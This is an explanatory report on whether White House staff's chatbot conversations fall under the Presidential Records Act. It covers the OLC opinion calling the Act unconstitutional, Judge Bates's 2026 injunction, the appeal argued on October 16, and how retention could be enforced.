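The same problem affects the links that some chatbots create for sharing a conversation. A link works only as long as the company keeps the page online, so saving the link in an official inbox doesn't save the conversation itself. *History depends on records that weren't built to last* (Melendez, 2026) describes archivists trying to preserve chats and cloud files before their formats become unreadable. If the conversation is saved as a plain document with the uploaded files attached, people will probably still be able to open it when the records become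 public.

### Classified material and the companies' access

Raskin and Garcia want every conversation kept, but they are also concerned about unsecured systems. These aims can conflict, because each copy on a company's servers is another that a hacker or a disloyal employee might reach.

If the aide's tariff memo contained classified estimates of Colombia's military strength, uploading it to a personal ChatGPT account would breach security and create a presidential record at the same time. She might want to delete the conversation, which would limit the breach but could destroy the only copy of the record. Forwarding it to her ordinary work e-mail would preserve the record but put the estimates on another unclassified system. The best course would be to tell security staff immediately, have them move a complete copy to a classified system, and then ask OpenAI to delete its copy.

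Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026) reports that the lawmakers also wanted to know whether chatbot providers can train their models on what government staff type. Training on a prompt does not reliably preserve it, because a model doesn't normally keep a transcript that an archivist could retrieve. Training may also be hard to undo, since deleting the conversation doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

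The government could argue that its ownership of presidential records prohibits such training, but a contract clause would be far easier to enforce. The White House has no contract to enforce when an aide uses her own account or a President uses somebody else's. This is the strongest security argument for giving staff an approved chatbot, since staff without an official tool are more likely to use a private one.

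### When the White House may delete a conversation

The White House doesn't have to keep every chatbot conversation until 2029, but the Act sets out a procedure for getting rid of one:

1. The President concludes that the record no longer has administrative, historical, informational or evidentiary value.
2. He asks for the Archivist's views on the proposed disposal and receives them in writing.
3. If the Archivist doesn't intend to consult Congress, the President can go ahead.
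4. If the Archivist thinks that the records may be of special interest to Congress, or that consulting Congress would be in the public interest, he must ask for its advice. The President then has to wait 60 days.

GSA describes these as legislative days, while Bates calls them calendar days. The statute counts calendar days of continuous session of Congress, excluding recesses of more than three days, so the wait can last well over two months.

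The Archivist can delay a disposal in this way but cannot veto it. Bates, citing an earlier appeals court decision, wrote that the President "retains the authority to destroy the material" once the waiting period is over. Congress would have to pass a law to stop him. The procedure still considerably protects a conversation like the one about Maduro, because the President would have to tell the Archivist he wanted to destroy it, and Congress might then find out.

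The White House could ask for the Archivist's views on a whole category of minor conversations at once, such as requests to correct spelling. It could not simply set the chatbot to erase every conversation after 30 days, because that would dispose of records without the Archivist's views. It would also erase questions about war along with questions about punctuation.

The disposal procedure doesn't excuse the loss of a conversation that the company deleted under its normal terms, because the President never decided that the conversation was worthless. The failure was that nobody saved a copy before the company deleted it.

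The 2026 records guidance doesn't mention the disposal procedure, and when Bates asked, the government's lawyers could not assure him that Trump would notify the Archivist before disposing of records.

### From the White House to the reading room

If the aide's conversation survives, NARA takes custody of it when Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029. Baron writes that NARA and White House staff generally begin planning a transfer years ahead, and that electronic records have made the work complex. Chatbots would add several companies' export formats. Accounts that nobody has listed by the final weeks are likely to be missed in the transfer.

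The Archivist may later dispose of records that NARA has appraised as having too little value to keep, so some chatbot conversations could reach the National Archives and never become public. For those that remain, the dates run as follows:

| Date | What happens to the aide's conversation |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | She uploads the memo and asks ChatGPT her question |
| March 21, 2027 | Last day to forward a copy from a personal account, if section 2209 applies |
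| January 20, 2029 | The term ends and NARA takes custody |
| January 20, 2034 | The public can request the conversation under FOIA, unless the President has restricted it |
| January 20, 2041 | The President's 12-year restrictions end |

The five-year wait is a maximum, and NARA can open a group of files earlier if it finishes processing them. Courts, Congress and later Presidents can obtain restricted records sooner.

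A President who wants the 12-year restrictions must specify them before leaving office. They cover only certain categories, including classified information about defense or foreign policy, trade secrets, personnel files and confidential communications that request or submit advice. The Act limits the advice category to communications between the President and his advisers, or among the advisers themselves. That category may not cover chatbot prompts, because a chatbot such as ChatGPT probably isn't an adviser in that sense.

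If the aide puts ChatGPT's prediction into a memo to her boss, the memo is advice between two advisers, and Trump could restrict access to it until 2041. Her conversation with ChatGPT might open seven years earlier. White House lawyers would object that her questions reveal the advice she was preparing. They might persuade an archivist, but they would have to extend the category of advice between advisers to a conversation with only one person in it.

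The same problem could arise with Grok. Raskin and Garcia describe the chatbot as a source of "policy advice". That makes good political sense, but it could later help anyone who wanted to keep the conversation closed, because the case for a 12-year restriction is stronger if Grok resembles an adviser. Musk's presence weakens that case, since it is harder to call a conversation confidential when it took place in front of a private citizen who owns the chatbot's maker.

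FOIA's usual exemptions still apply after 2034, except that the PRA does not let NARA withhold presidential records under the exemption for internal deliberations. HUD used that exemption to refuse Democracy Forward's request for chatbot prompts. After the restrictions end, the public may therefore see more of a White House aide's chatbot conversation than it can see today of a similar one at an agency.

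The former President and the President then in office have one more chance to object. Once the Archivist decides to release a record, he must notify both and wait 60 days, which either can extend by up to 30. If the former President claims executive privilege, the sitting President has 30 days to decide whether to support the claim. If he supports it, the record stays closed unless he withdraws his support or a final court order requires its release. If he rejects it or does nothing, the Archivist must release the record 90 days after receiving the claim, unless a court orders otherwise.

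Requests can also wait a long time before they reach that stage. Records from Trump's first term became open to FOIA requests in January 2026, and by that spring the Freedom of the Press Foundation alone had 15 pending requests for them. A historian who requests the aide's conversation on the first possible day in 2034 will probably have to wait behind other requests.

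## Whether the Presidential Records Act still binds the White House

The Presidential Records Act is still law for now. OLC can advise the executive branch to disregard a statute, but only Congress can repeal one, and no court has held the Act invalid. Judge Bates has ordered the President's staff to comply with it, but his order is preliminary and does not cover the President or the Vice President, and the government has appealed. A historian will be able to request a White House aide's chatbot conversation in 2034 only if the Act survives until then.

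OLC's view still matters inside the government because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*, the executive branch customarily treats OLC opinions as binding. Without Bates's order, an aide deciding whether to save a conversation with Claude would have official advice that the PRA didn't require saving it.

### The powers OLC says Congress lacks

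T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, signed the 52-page opinion on April 1, 2026. White House Counsel David Warrington said the next day that he had requested it because "Congress never had the Article I power" to regulate the President's records as the PRA does. (Article I of the Constitution sets out most of Congress's powers.) In its complaint, the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) alleged that OLC gave the White House "what it requested". Warrington's explanation makes that suspicion reasonable but does not show that OLC's reasoning is wrong.

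In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), Gaiser gave two reasons for rejecting the Act. Congress had no power to pass it, and it strengthens Congress at the expense of the President's independence. He considered five powers that might support the Act:

- **Oversight.** Congress can demand information that it needs to write laws. Gaiser applied four questions from *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), in which the Supreme Court limited House subpoenas for Trump's financial records. They concern whether Congress has a valid legislative purpose, whether it could get the information elsewhere, whether it asks for too much, and how heavily it burdens the President. Gaiser found that Congress had no particular legislation in mind, could usually ask the agencies instead, and had demanded nearly everything.
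- **Preservation.** Congress can require someone to keep documents only to support its work on legislation, not for the sake of history.
- **Control of agencies.** Congress may be able to regulate the records of offices it creates, but the Constitution created the presidency.
- **Spending.** Congress pays for the White House's computers, but that doesn't entitle it to regulate how the President does his job.
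- **Helping the President.** Congress can pass laws that help a President use his powers. Gaiser thought the PRA did the opposite.

He compared the PRA to an imaginary Judicial Records Act that would claim the papers of Supreme Court justices. He wrote that Congress also funds the Court's buildings and staff, but that this funding would not allow it to invade the justices' "deliberative secrecy."

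His third point does not apply to the Federal Records Act. Whatever happens to the Presidential Records Act, an analyst at the Office of Management and Budget would still have to follow the agency recordkeeping rules for her ChatGPT conversations.

OLC's best evidence is historical. From George Washington until Richard Nixon, Presidents treated their official papers as their own, and Congress sometimes paid large sums for them. Former President William Howard Taft wrote in 1916 that the President's office "is not a recording office". Courts give weight to long practice in disputes between the branches. But this history mainly shows that Congress chose not to legislate, rather than that it lacked the power to.

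Gaiser dismissed Presidents' later compliance with the PRA, arguing that a President's restraint cannot make an unconstitutional law valid. The principle is fair, but it also weakens his case, because Congress's restraint before 1974 could not give away a power the Constitution had granted it.

The comparison with *Mazars* is weaker. In that case, the House committees themselves wanted to read Trump's financial records. Under the PRA, a President keeps control of his records while in office, and most of them later go to the public through the National Archives. Gaiser took this arrangement as proof that the Act has no legislative purpose. A simpler explanation is that Congress wasn't using its oversight power, in which case failing the test for that power proves little.

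Chatbots also weaken Gaiser's argument about preservation. He wrote that justifying the Act as a way to protect evidence requires assuming that Congress will someday need the records, that the President would otherwise destroy them, and that Congress could not act quickly enough to stop him. He added that the law presumes a President acts in good faith. But a chatbot company may delete a conversation under its ordinary terms, without any bad faith on the President's part. Congress is also unlikely to act in time if it doesn't know the conversation took place. TIME reported Trump's December 2025 session with Grok about ten months later.

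Gaiser accepted that a proper subpoena might temporarily prevent the President from destroying the evidence that Congress had asked for. So even on OLC's view, Congress might be able to protect a particular Grok transcript by subpoenaing it, though Raskin and Garcia's letter is not a subpoena.

### Why a 1977 Supreme Court ruling did not settle the matter

The obvious obstacle for OLC was *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*. After Nixon resigned, Congress passed a law taking control of some 42 million pages of his documents and 880 tape recordings. He sued, and in 1977 the Supreme Court upheld the law. The justices found that it did not stop the executive branch from doing its constitutional work, because the materials stayed within that branch, archivists would screen them, and the law barred the release of anything protected by a valid privilege. The Court also accepted that Congress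 could replace the "hit-or-miss approach" of earlier years with regular procedures. Congress passed the PRA the following year.

The Office of Legal Counsel first tried to distinguish the case. It said the 1974 law dealt with one former President's existing papers, which prosecutors needed and which could be destroyed under an agreement he had made, while the PRA applies to every President indefinitely and covers records that don't exist yet. OLC also pointed out that Nixon never argued that Congress lacked an Article I power to pass the law, so the Court had no reason to decide that question.

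The second distinction is stronger, because a court's ruling carries much less authority on a question that nobody raised. The first is a real difference, but it doesn't clearly favor OLC. Taking papers that a President already has is arguably harsher than telling future Presidents in advance that they won't own theirs. A federal appeals court held in 1992 that Nixon had owned his papers and that the government owed him compensation.

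As a fallback, OLC argued that the Supreme Court got *Nixon* wrong. Gaiser objected that the justices had relied on earlier laws about agency records, even though Congress creates agencies but did not create the presidency. He also thought they had paid too little attention to the President's independence, as distinct from the confidentiality of his papers. In his view, a right to claim executive privilege later doesn't solve the problem, because an adviser cannot know whether a President will claim it or whether a court will uphold the claim. An executive branch lawyer can make these arguments, but lower courts cannot overrule *Nixon*.

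In 1978 an OLC official, Lawrence Hammond, testified to Congress about the legislation. Relying on *Nixon*, he said that declaring the President's official papers public property was "not subject to serious challenge". Gaiser wrote in a footnote that this advice "has not withstood the test of time".

Finally, Gaiser considered whether any part of the Act could survive. Two provisions looked fairly harmless. One lets the Archivist store records for a sitting President, and the other has the Archivist consult Congress before a President disposes of records of special interest. Gaiser concluded that Congress would not have wanted these provisions on their own, because its main aim was public access after a presidency. He conceded that the question might be closer if Congress or the Archivist could require the President to keep a record. This is odd, because OLC used the President's freedom to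 destroy records after the waiting period as a reason to discard the whole Act, even though that freedom makes the Act less intrusive.

### What Warrington told staff to keep

Warrington issued his memo, the 2026 records guidance, the next day. Besides telling EOP staff to preserve material related to their duties, he told them that:

- the medium of the material does not matter
- they should use their official e-mail accounts for all work-related communications
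- they may not take any records with them when they leave.

On its own, the first of these instructions would cover a conversation with a chatbot such as ChatGPT, since it is work material in another medium. An aide who followed the instruction would save both her prompt and the answer.

The trouble starts with Warrington's exception for text messages, under which staff need not keep a text without unique information. He also encouraged staff to move any unique information into "a more accessible format, such as an email or memorandum". Judge Bates noticed what happens when someone follows both instructions:

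1. An aide receives a text with information that exists nowhere else. She has to keep it.
2. She copies the information into a memo, as Warrington encouraged.
3. The text no longer contains anything unique, so she can delete it.

Bates concluded that "almost no texts would ever be preserved". An aide can discard a text immediately if it contains no unique information, or after doing what Warrington suggested if it does.

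If the White House extended this exception to chatbots, an aide could delete a whole conversation with Claude after copying whatever seemed unique into a memo.

Warrington addressed the guidance only to staff, so it has no instructions for records that Trump or Vice President JD Vance creates or discards.

The guidance also has a weaker legal basis than the PRA. The government's lawyers twice told Bates that the guidance rested on the President's constitutional authority, not on any statute. Trump could therefore withdraw it at any time, while only Congress can change the Act. Even a White House policy that broadly preserved chatbot records would have the same weakness if the PRA were void.

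### How historians could sue over records they cannot yet request

The American Historical Association and American Oversight sued four days after Warrington's memo. The Freedom of the Press Foundation and CREW followed on April 24. Judge Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard both cases on May 13 and decided them together a week later in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026). Because the plaintiffs wanted a preliminary injunction, he had to decide whether they were likely to win, without reaching a final judgment.

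The plaintiffs first had to show standing, which means an injury that the defendants caused and a court could remedy. Their injury was the loss of information. Historians in the association regularly use presidential records and planned to request this administration's once the law allowed.

The government replied that the guidance already met the PRA's preservation requirements, so nobody had suffered an injury. Bates answered that a court has to assume a plaintiff's legal claim is correct when it considers standing. He also found a substantial risk that the White House was failing to comply fully for three kinds of records:

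- electronic records from personal rather than official devices
- records that the President or Vice President creates
- records that the President discards.

The government also noted that the plaintiffs could not request today's records for at least eight years. Bates thought this was irrelevant because records deleted now won't be available then.

He found no injury from the National Archives, which was still preserving records and processing requests, or from the Justice Department, which has no duties under the Act. The White House was the only remaining possible source of injury.

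A similar argument for standing could work for chatbot conversations. A historian would need to show a substantial risk of losing such records, not that a particular Grok transcript was gone. But the plaintiffs' evidence concerned messages and White House policy, and Bates did not mention chatbots, so a new plaintiff would need evidence of how White House staff use chatbots and save the conversations.

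The government then argued that courts cannot review how a President manages his records. It had strong precedents, including the one that defeated CREW's lawsuit over disappearing messages. But those precedents protect decisions a President makes under the PRA, and this White House had called the PRA void and said it was acting on the President's own authority. Bates therefore treated the dispute as constitutional and turned to *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court rejected Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a President's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

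The White House had in effect given up its best defense by not accepting the Presidential Records Act. It would have been much harder to sue if it had accepted the Act and merely failed to preserve chatbot conversations properly.

### Whether presidential papers are federal property

Bates found two likely sources of power for the Act. The first is the Property Clause, in Article IV of the Constitution, which lets Congress make rules for "the Territory or other Property belonging to the United States". OLC had not discussed it. The government's lawyers raised four objections in court:

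- **"Other Property" means something like land, because it follows "Territory".** Bates replied that a single word isn't a list. If a will leaves someone a "farm, field, lake, barn, house, and other property", the last phrase might cover only real estate, but "land and other property" has no such limit. The Supreme Court has applied the clause to electricity and wild animals.
- **The clause is in Article IV, not with Congress's main powers in Article I.** Bates saw no reason why its location should change the meaning of its words.
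- **Nobody at the founding expected presidential papers to become government property.** He answered that courts apply the public meaning of the text, not the framers' unstated expectations.
- **Congress cannot turn a President's private papers into public property.** Bates reasoned that the government generally has a property interest in what its officials produce at work. Congress had left that interest unused for most of the country's history and was free to claim it for future Presidents.

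The last objection is the hardest to answer. The government owed Nixon compensation for taking his papers, which is a little awkward if it always had an interest in them. Bates answered that Nixon had acquired his papers under the old custom, while a President who takes office under the PRA never owns the official records. That is a good answer, because Congress changed the rule before any of these later Presidents could have relied on the old one. Bates added that even if a President did own his papers, Congress could take them for public use and pay him.

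Bates had no reason to consider whether the government owns a chatbot's output. A prompt is easily the work product of the official who typed it, but an output comes from a company's software and may stay on the company's server. The government's ownership of White House paper and computers also does little to support a claim to Grok's answer if Trump read it on Musk's phone. The Property Clause therefore supports public ownership of Trump's question about Maduro better than public ownership of Grok's answer.

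The PRA covers letters and memos that outsiders write to the President, so a court that accepted Bates's reasoning might see no difference between those and chatbot outputs. But a letter usually arrives as an object that the White House can hold. A lawyer for the lawmakers would do better to rely, for outputs, mainly on Bates's second source of power.

### Whether the Act helps the executive branch or obstructs it

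The Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress pass laws to carry out its own listed powers and those the Constitution gives to the government as a whole or to any "Department or Officer thereof". The government argued that every such law must rest on one of Congress's specific powers. Bates replied that this ignored the second half of the clause, which lets Congress regulate how the other branches operate. In 1882, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on federal employees giving one another money for political purposes, because the ban promoted "efficiency and integrity" in their work.

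In Bates's view, the PRA serves similar aims by discouraging misconduct and letting a new President find out what the previous one decided and why. This reasoning doesn't depend on who wrote a document or whose server holds it, so it applies to a chatbot's output as much as to a prompt. If Grok's answer contributed to a decision about Venezuela, a later President dealing with Venezuela might need to know that.

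Bates wrote that OLC had mentioned neither the Property Clause nor the Necessary and Proper Clause. OLC did not mention the Property Clause, but Gaiser discussed the Necessary and Proper Clause at some length and concluded that a law that "burdens rather than facilitates" the President's work falls outside it. Bates and Gaiser disagreed about whom the Act has to help. Gaiser considered the President who must keep the records, and Bates also considered later Presidents.

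Bates has the better reading. The clause refers to powers that belong to offices, and the presidency continues after each President leaves, so a law can help the office even if it inconveniences a particular President.

The government also repeated OLC's warning that if Congress can regulate a President's records, it could regulate the justices' records too. "Perhaps," Bates wrote, adding that such a law would need its own analysis because judges serve for life and the Court has several members. His answer leaves the worry largely unresolved, but uncertainty about a hypothetical law is a poor reason to strike down the Presidential Records Act.

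### The burden on the President and his advisers

Even a law within Congress's powers can be unconstitutional if it interferes too much with the President's powers. Bates thought *Nixon* and *Mazars* were relevant but didn't decide the case, because *Nixon* involved a different statute and *Mazars* involved a power to investigate that Congress didn't need here. He drew on both to consider the Act's purpose, how well its terms fit that purpose, and how much it hinders the President.

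The government claimed that the Act discourages advisers from speaking frankly. Bates answered that their advice stays closed for at least five years after a presidency and sometimes for twelve, and that a former President can defend a claim of privilege in court. The Supreme Court had already held in *Nixon* that advisers don't need an absolute guarantee of secrecy.

The government also claimed that keeping records takes staff away from more important work. But it gave no evidence of how much time or money the White House spends on compliance, and at the hearing its lawyers couldn't name a case in which the paperwork required by a valid law violated the separation of powers. Bates noted that every President had worked under the Act, including Trump in his first term, and that Warrington's guidance imposed similar work on the same staff. If the guidance met the PRA's requirements, as the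 government said, it was hard to see why those requirements were unbearable.

Other critics also stressed how new the objection was. In a May 4 letter posted by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), lawmakers told Gaiser that the Justice Department had never before questioned the Act's constitutionality. Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* adds that essentially no scholarly commentary had questioned it either. A new argument can be right, but long compliance is good evidence that the Act is not crippling in practice, because a White House that found it so would probably have complained.

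The argument about frank advice applies to the people who use chatbots, not to the chatbots' answers. Users might hold back if they expect historians to read their prompts in 2034. An aide who doesn't understand how a tariff works may ask ChatGPT because she would rather not ask a colleague, and she may hesitate if the question will end up in a presidential library.

This is a real drawback, and probably the government's best argument for treating chatbots differently. But the embarrassment would come years later, and an aide who knows her account is archived can still look up the basics somewhere else. Keeping records should also take little work if the White House approves a chatbot that saves conversations automatically.

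### Whom the injunction covers

Bates ordered the remaining defendants to comply with the PRA and not to rely on the OLC opinion or the 2026 records guidance. These defendants include the White House Office, the National Security Council, the Office of the Vice President and several senior officials, such as Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. According to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026), they must preserve text messages, including those on Signal. The order requires compliance with the whole Act, so it also covers any chatbot conversation that is a presidential record.

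The injunction removes the most convenient excuse staff had for deleting a chatbot exchange. While it stands, a White House lawyer cannot extend Warrington's exception for texts to chatbots, because the White House may not rely on that exception even for texts. A lawyer could still argue that an aide never "received" an answer she read on a screen, since that argument concerns what the Act means, not whether it applies.

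The order does not bind the President or Vice President, though the PRA still applies to both. Courts generally refuse to issue injunctions against a President over his official duties. Whether they can issue them against a Vice President is less settled, and Bates avoided that question by directing the order at the Vice President's staff.

Bates expected the order to protect many of the President's own records anyway, because Presidents often send material to aides, who must then preserve it. That works well for memos and e-mails but less well for a chatbot, which people can use alone. Suppose that Trump asks Grok about Venezuela again:

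- If he dictates the question to an aide, who types it on her phone, she has created a presidential record and the injunction requires her to preserve it.
- If he types the question himself and sends an aide a screenshot of the answer, she must preserve the screenshot. The rest of the conversation may exist only on his phone.
- If he types the question himself and shows nobody, no one under the order has anything to preserve.
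- If he uses Musk's phone, the conversation stays with someone who was never a defendant.

The last two cases are the most worrying because the government has conceded that White House systems would not automatically save records Trump creates on a personal device. Its lawyers were discussing presidential records in general, but a private chatbot session closely fits what they described. Such a session could also fall into all three of Bates's categories if Trump created the record on his own phone and then deleted it.

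The historians had asked Bates to make officials tell the court whenever they knew that Trump had destroyed or failed to keep a record. He refused, calling the request unadministrable and "overly intrusive". If an aide saw Trump delete a conversation with Grok, the injunction would therefore not require the aide to report it to the judge.

### The appeal and the October 16 argument

The government appealed both decisions to the federal appeals court in Washington (Nos. 26-5185 and 26-5186). The historians and watchdog groups filed their response on August 19. A week later, three groups filed briefs supporting them, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026).

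Raskin and Garcia helped lead the lawmakers' brief, which 106 members of Congress backed, so they knew when they wrote to Trump on October 28 that the government disputed the Act's validity. They were still right to treat the Act as binding, because Bates's injunction was in force and no higher court had disagreed with him.

Three judges heard the appeal on October 16: Obama appointees Cornelia Pillard and Patricia Millett, and Trump appointee Justin Walker. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reported that the judges "hounded" the government's lawyer as they looked for the limit of a President's authority over his work documents. Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting, gives a fuller account.

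John Bailey, for the Justice Department, argued that the Act intrudes on the presidency and has outlived its usefulness. He warned that a future President might use the records to embarrass a predecessor's staff. Pillard called this "such a sad and such a partisan view". She said it assumed that the separation of powers protects only the current President. Gaiser and Bates have a similar disagreement about whom the Act has to help. Millett asked how Presidents had gotten reliable advice for decades under the Act.

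The judges also asked what private ownership would allow. A President could sell his records or bequeath them to his family, and Pillard suggested that a family member might then sell them to a hostile foreign government. Bailey answered that the records would be safer with the President who made them than with a successor who opposed him. On Bailey's theory, Trump would own a transcript of his questions about capturing Maduro and could sell it.

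Walker had concerns about the Act itself and asked whether Congress could demand similar disclosure from the Supreme Court, a comparison OLC had made in April. Daniel Jacobson, representing the challengers, answered that the presidency differs from the judiciary and that "No branch is hermetically sealed from proper regulation."

Walker also asked whether a foreign adversary could use AI to mine the stored records. The worry is sensible, since AI can search millions of pages far faster than analysts can, but it is mainly a reason to secure the archive. The company that runs a chatbot may already have a copy of the conversation, and destroying the White House's copy would not remove it.

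Pillard's and Millett's questions suggest that the government is likely to lose, although judges sometimes test the side they end up supporting. The panel does not appear to have ruled by December 5, 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Do Americans own the president's papers?*, noted before the oral argument that the case could reach the Supreme Court, which, unlike the lower courts, could reconsider *Nixon*.

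The appeals court could also end the injunction without ruling on whether the Act is constitutional, by deciding that the historians and watchdog groups lacked standing. The Act would remain law, but White House staff could again follow OLC's advice and Warrington's guidance, including his exception for texts.

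## The White House's answer and who can enforce the duty

The White House has given only a one-sentence public answer to Raskin and Garcia's letter. "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law," an unnamed official told Politico, as Kimmins reported on October 29. Thirteen days earlier, the Justice Department had argued before three appeals judges that the main law in question is unconstitutional.

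### What the official's answer leaves open

Someone could truthfully say that sentence whether they accept the PRA or think it is void. If "the law" includes the Act, as Judge Bates held in May, the White House has to keep official prompts. If OLC is right, the Act requires nothing, and the White House decides for itself what to save. The official also didn't say whether a prompt counts as a record. The White House could therefore stand by the statement even if it kept no chatbot conversations.

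The White House was more open in April about setting its own rules. After historians sued over the OLC opinion, spokeswoman Abigail Jackson said Trump would "maintain a rigorous records retention program" (Lucas, 2026, *Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion*). She said staff learn to preserve material related to the performance of their duties "for historical value", to the administrative record of policy decisions, and to litigation needs. Trump's question about capturing Maduro has historical value by almost any standard. An aide's abandoned question about a tariff may not fit any of her categories, although the PRA covers it.

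Later that month, a group of Senate Democrats asked the White House to confirm by May 8 that it would continue to follow the PRA, and requested a briefing on how it managed records (Schiff 2026, *Sen. Schiff and Colleagues to WHCO on OLC Opinion on PRA*). Jackson replied that the senators had misunderstood the policy, under which "important records will be preserved", according to Good Morning America's *Senate Democrats press White House*. This reply did not confirm that the White House would follow the PRA. The PRA has no test of importance, and an aide deciding what is important today has to guess what a historian will want in 2034.

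The October answer is slightly better for the lawmakers because it refers to the law rather than to a White House policy. Bates's injunction, issued between the two statements, may explain the change. But an anonymous remark to a reporter doesn't commit the White House to anything, and the official didn't say that the White House saves chatbot conversations, which would have been easy to say if it does.

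Few others have commented on the record. The Daily Beast asked Musk for comment, but Kimmins's article includes no reply. AFP's report in The Korea Times quotes no Republican, archivist or records lawyer on the letter. Politico treated the letter partly as campaign news, calling it "a preview of what's to come" if Democrats won the House, in a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *Democrats Want Trump’s Conversations with Grok* (2026).

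### The election and the November 11 deadline

Democrats won the House on November 3. They will control both chambers from January, according to *White House Rebuffs Robert Garcia, Democrats’ Demands for Trump Circle Oversight* (Gooding, 2026). Garcia is the incoming chair of the Oversight Committee. Raskin will probably chair the Judiciary Committee, since Cortellessa described him before the election as next in line if Democrats won. The House formally elects its chairs when the new Congress meets.

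The White House responded quickly to the result. On November 9, Will Scharf, who now holds Warrington's old post as White House Counsel, warned Garcia that Democrats' threats of oversight could amount to crimes, according to ABC News' *Top White House lawyer warns Democrats* (2026). He added that congressional subpoenas could lead to executive branch investigations, according to CBS News' *Top White House lawyer warns of "blatant criminality" in Democrats' investigations push* (2026). Garcia answered on November 11 that Congress can investigate the executive branch without White House approval, according to EconoTimes' *Garcia Cites Constitution as White House Warns on Oversight Probes* (2026).

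November 11 was also the deadline for the briefing on chatbots. As of December 5, neither the White House nor the two lawmakers appear to have announced that it took place. It could have happened privately, but Scharf's next letter makes that unlikely. On November 18, he told senior Democrats on House and Senate committees that they did not yet hold power, so officials did not need to honor their requests. He wrote that the purpose of their letters was "not legitimate oversight but to harass and aggrandize".

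Gooding's account doesn't mention the chatbot letter, so it is unclear whether Scharf had it in mind. Scharf's point about power is a fair answer to the request for a briefing, which nobody in the minority can compel. It doesn't answer the demand for preservation, because the duty to keep presidential records comes from the PRA, and for White House staff also from the injunction, regardless of who asks. Scharf also complained that some letters accused thousands of government employees, without evidence, of conspiring to break the Federal Records Act. Raskin and Garcia's claim about chatbots is based on the PRA instead, and it doesn't depend on anyone having deleted anything.

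Garcia moved on to other subjects. On the day of Scharf's second letter, he released preservation letters to Donald Trump Jr., Eric Trump, Jared Kushner, Vice President Vance and others. Sprunt (2026) counted 13 recipients in *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*. House Oversight Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Launches Document Preservation Letters* (2026) lists the topics as Trump family corruption, corporate corruption, misconduct at the Department of Homeland Security and the Jeffrey Epstein files. Chatbots were not among his main priorities in November, though they may come up again in January.

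### Why judges are reluctant to supervise a President's records

If a historian suspected that Trump was deleting chatbot conversations and sued, the main obstacle would be *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), an earlier ruling in the e-mail lawsuit that later produced the decision on printouts. The researchers had asked a judge to stop the White House from erasing its e-mail backup tapes. The federal appeals court in Washington held that they could not sue to challenge the President's compliance with the PRA, for two reasons.

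The researchers had relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging what federal agencies do. The judges would not assume that Congress meant that law to cover the President when it had not clearly said so. They also reasoned that lawsuits would upset the compromise Congress had made in the PRA. The PRA gives a sitting President almost complete control of his records, gives the Archivist and Congress small roles when he wants to dispose of some, and gives private citizens no role during his term.

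The same ruling allowed broader lawsuits over agency records. People could sue to challenge an agency's recordkeeping guidelines, or if the agency head or the Archivist failed to ask the Attorney General to act against unlawful destruction.

Bates held that *Armstrong v. Bush* did not bar the historians' case because this White House had denied that the PRA bound it. The White House could therefore improve its legal position by withdrawing the OLC opinion and promising to comply, and the historians might then lose their case.

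Judges are also wary of giving a President orders. In 1867 the Supreme Court refused to stop Andrew Johnson from enforcing the Reconstruction laws, partly because it doubted it could enforce an order if he disobeyed. Courts usually avoid this problem by ordering a subordinate instead. In the 1952 steel mills case, the defendant was Truman's commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer. An order against Sawyer was enough because Truman needed him to run the mills.

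A President can delete a chatbot conversation from a private account himself, so a court order against his staff does little to preserve it. If the White House bought the account, a judge can order the staff who administer it to turn off deletion and keep the logs, including the President's.

An aide who defies an injunction risks contempt of court. A judge can fine or jail her until she obeys, or punish her afterward for criminal contempt. The President can pardon criminal contempt, which weakens the threat for an aide who deleted something at his request. Staff changes are less of an obstacle to enforcement. House Oversight Democrats' November release calls Stephen Miller the White House chief of staff, the post Susie Wiles held when Bates issued his injunction, but an order against a chief of staff ordinarily binds the successor too.

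Courts have been more willing to order presidents to produce evidence. In 1974 the Supreme Court made Richard Nixon hand over tapes of his conversations for a criminal trial. If prosecutors or defendants needed the Grok conversation for a trial, a judge could probably order Trump to produce it. That order would protect only that conversation for that case, far less than Raskin and Garcia asked for.

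### What the Archivist can and cannot do

Raskin has found this easier with an agency. On November 17, 2025, he wrote a letter alleging that the head of the Justice Department's "Weaponization Working Group" had used personal devices and disappearing messages for official business. Four days later, the National Archives (2025) wrote to the department's records officer about "an allegation of unauthorized disposition", citing a federal regulation. Raskin was in the minority then too, and his letter had no legal force, but it worked because the FRA gives the Archivist a procedure to follow. If an agency head won't act to recover unlawfully removed records, the Archivist must ask the Attorney General to act and must tell Congress.

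The PRA has no such procedure. If Raskin sent the Archivist proof that an aide in the White House Office had deleted her ChatGPT history, the Archivist could advise the White House and tell Congress about the problem, but could not open a comparable case. An Archivist who pressed too hard would also risk being removed by the President. Trump dismissed Archivist Colleen Shogan in February 2025.

Garcia has used the FRA, the stronger statute, where he can. In August 2026 he wrote to 40 agencies and the National Archives about their duties under it, including for messages on apps like Signal, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia Demands Agencies Not Destroy Records* (2026). The same approach could cover a chatbot conversation at the Office of Management and Budget or the Pentagon, if the conversation is a federal record.

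The government's one strong remedy under the PRA is to sue for the return of records it owns. Peter Navarro, a trade adviser in Trump's first term, used a private e-mail account for White House work and kept the messages after he left. The Justice Department sued him in 2022, as any owner might sue to recover property. Navarro argued that the PRA gave the government no way to enforce it. A federal judge ordered him to hand over the presidential records in 2023, and the appeals court upheld the order the next year.

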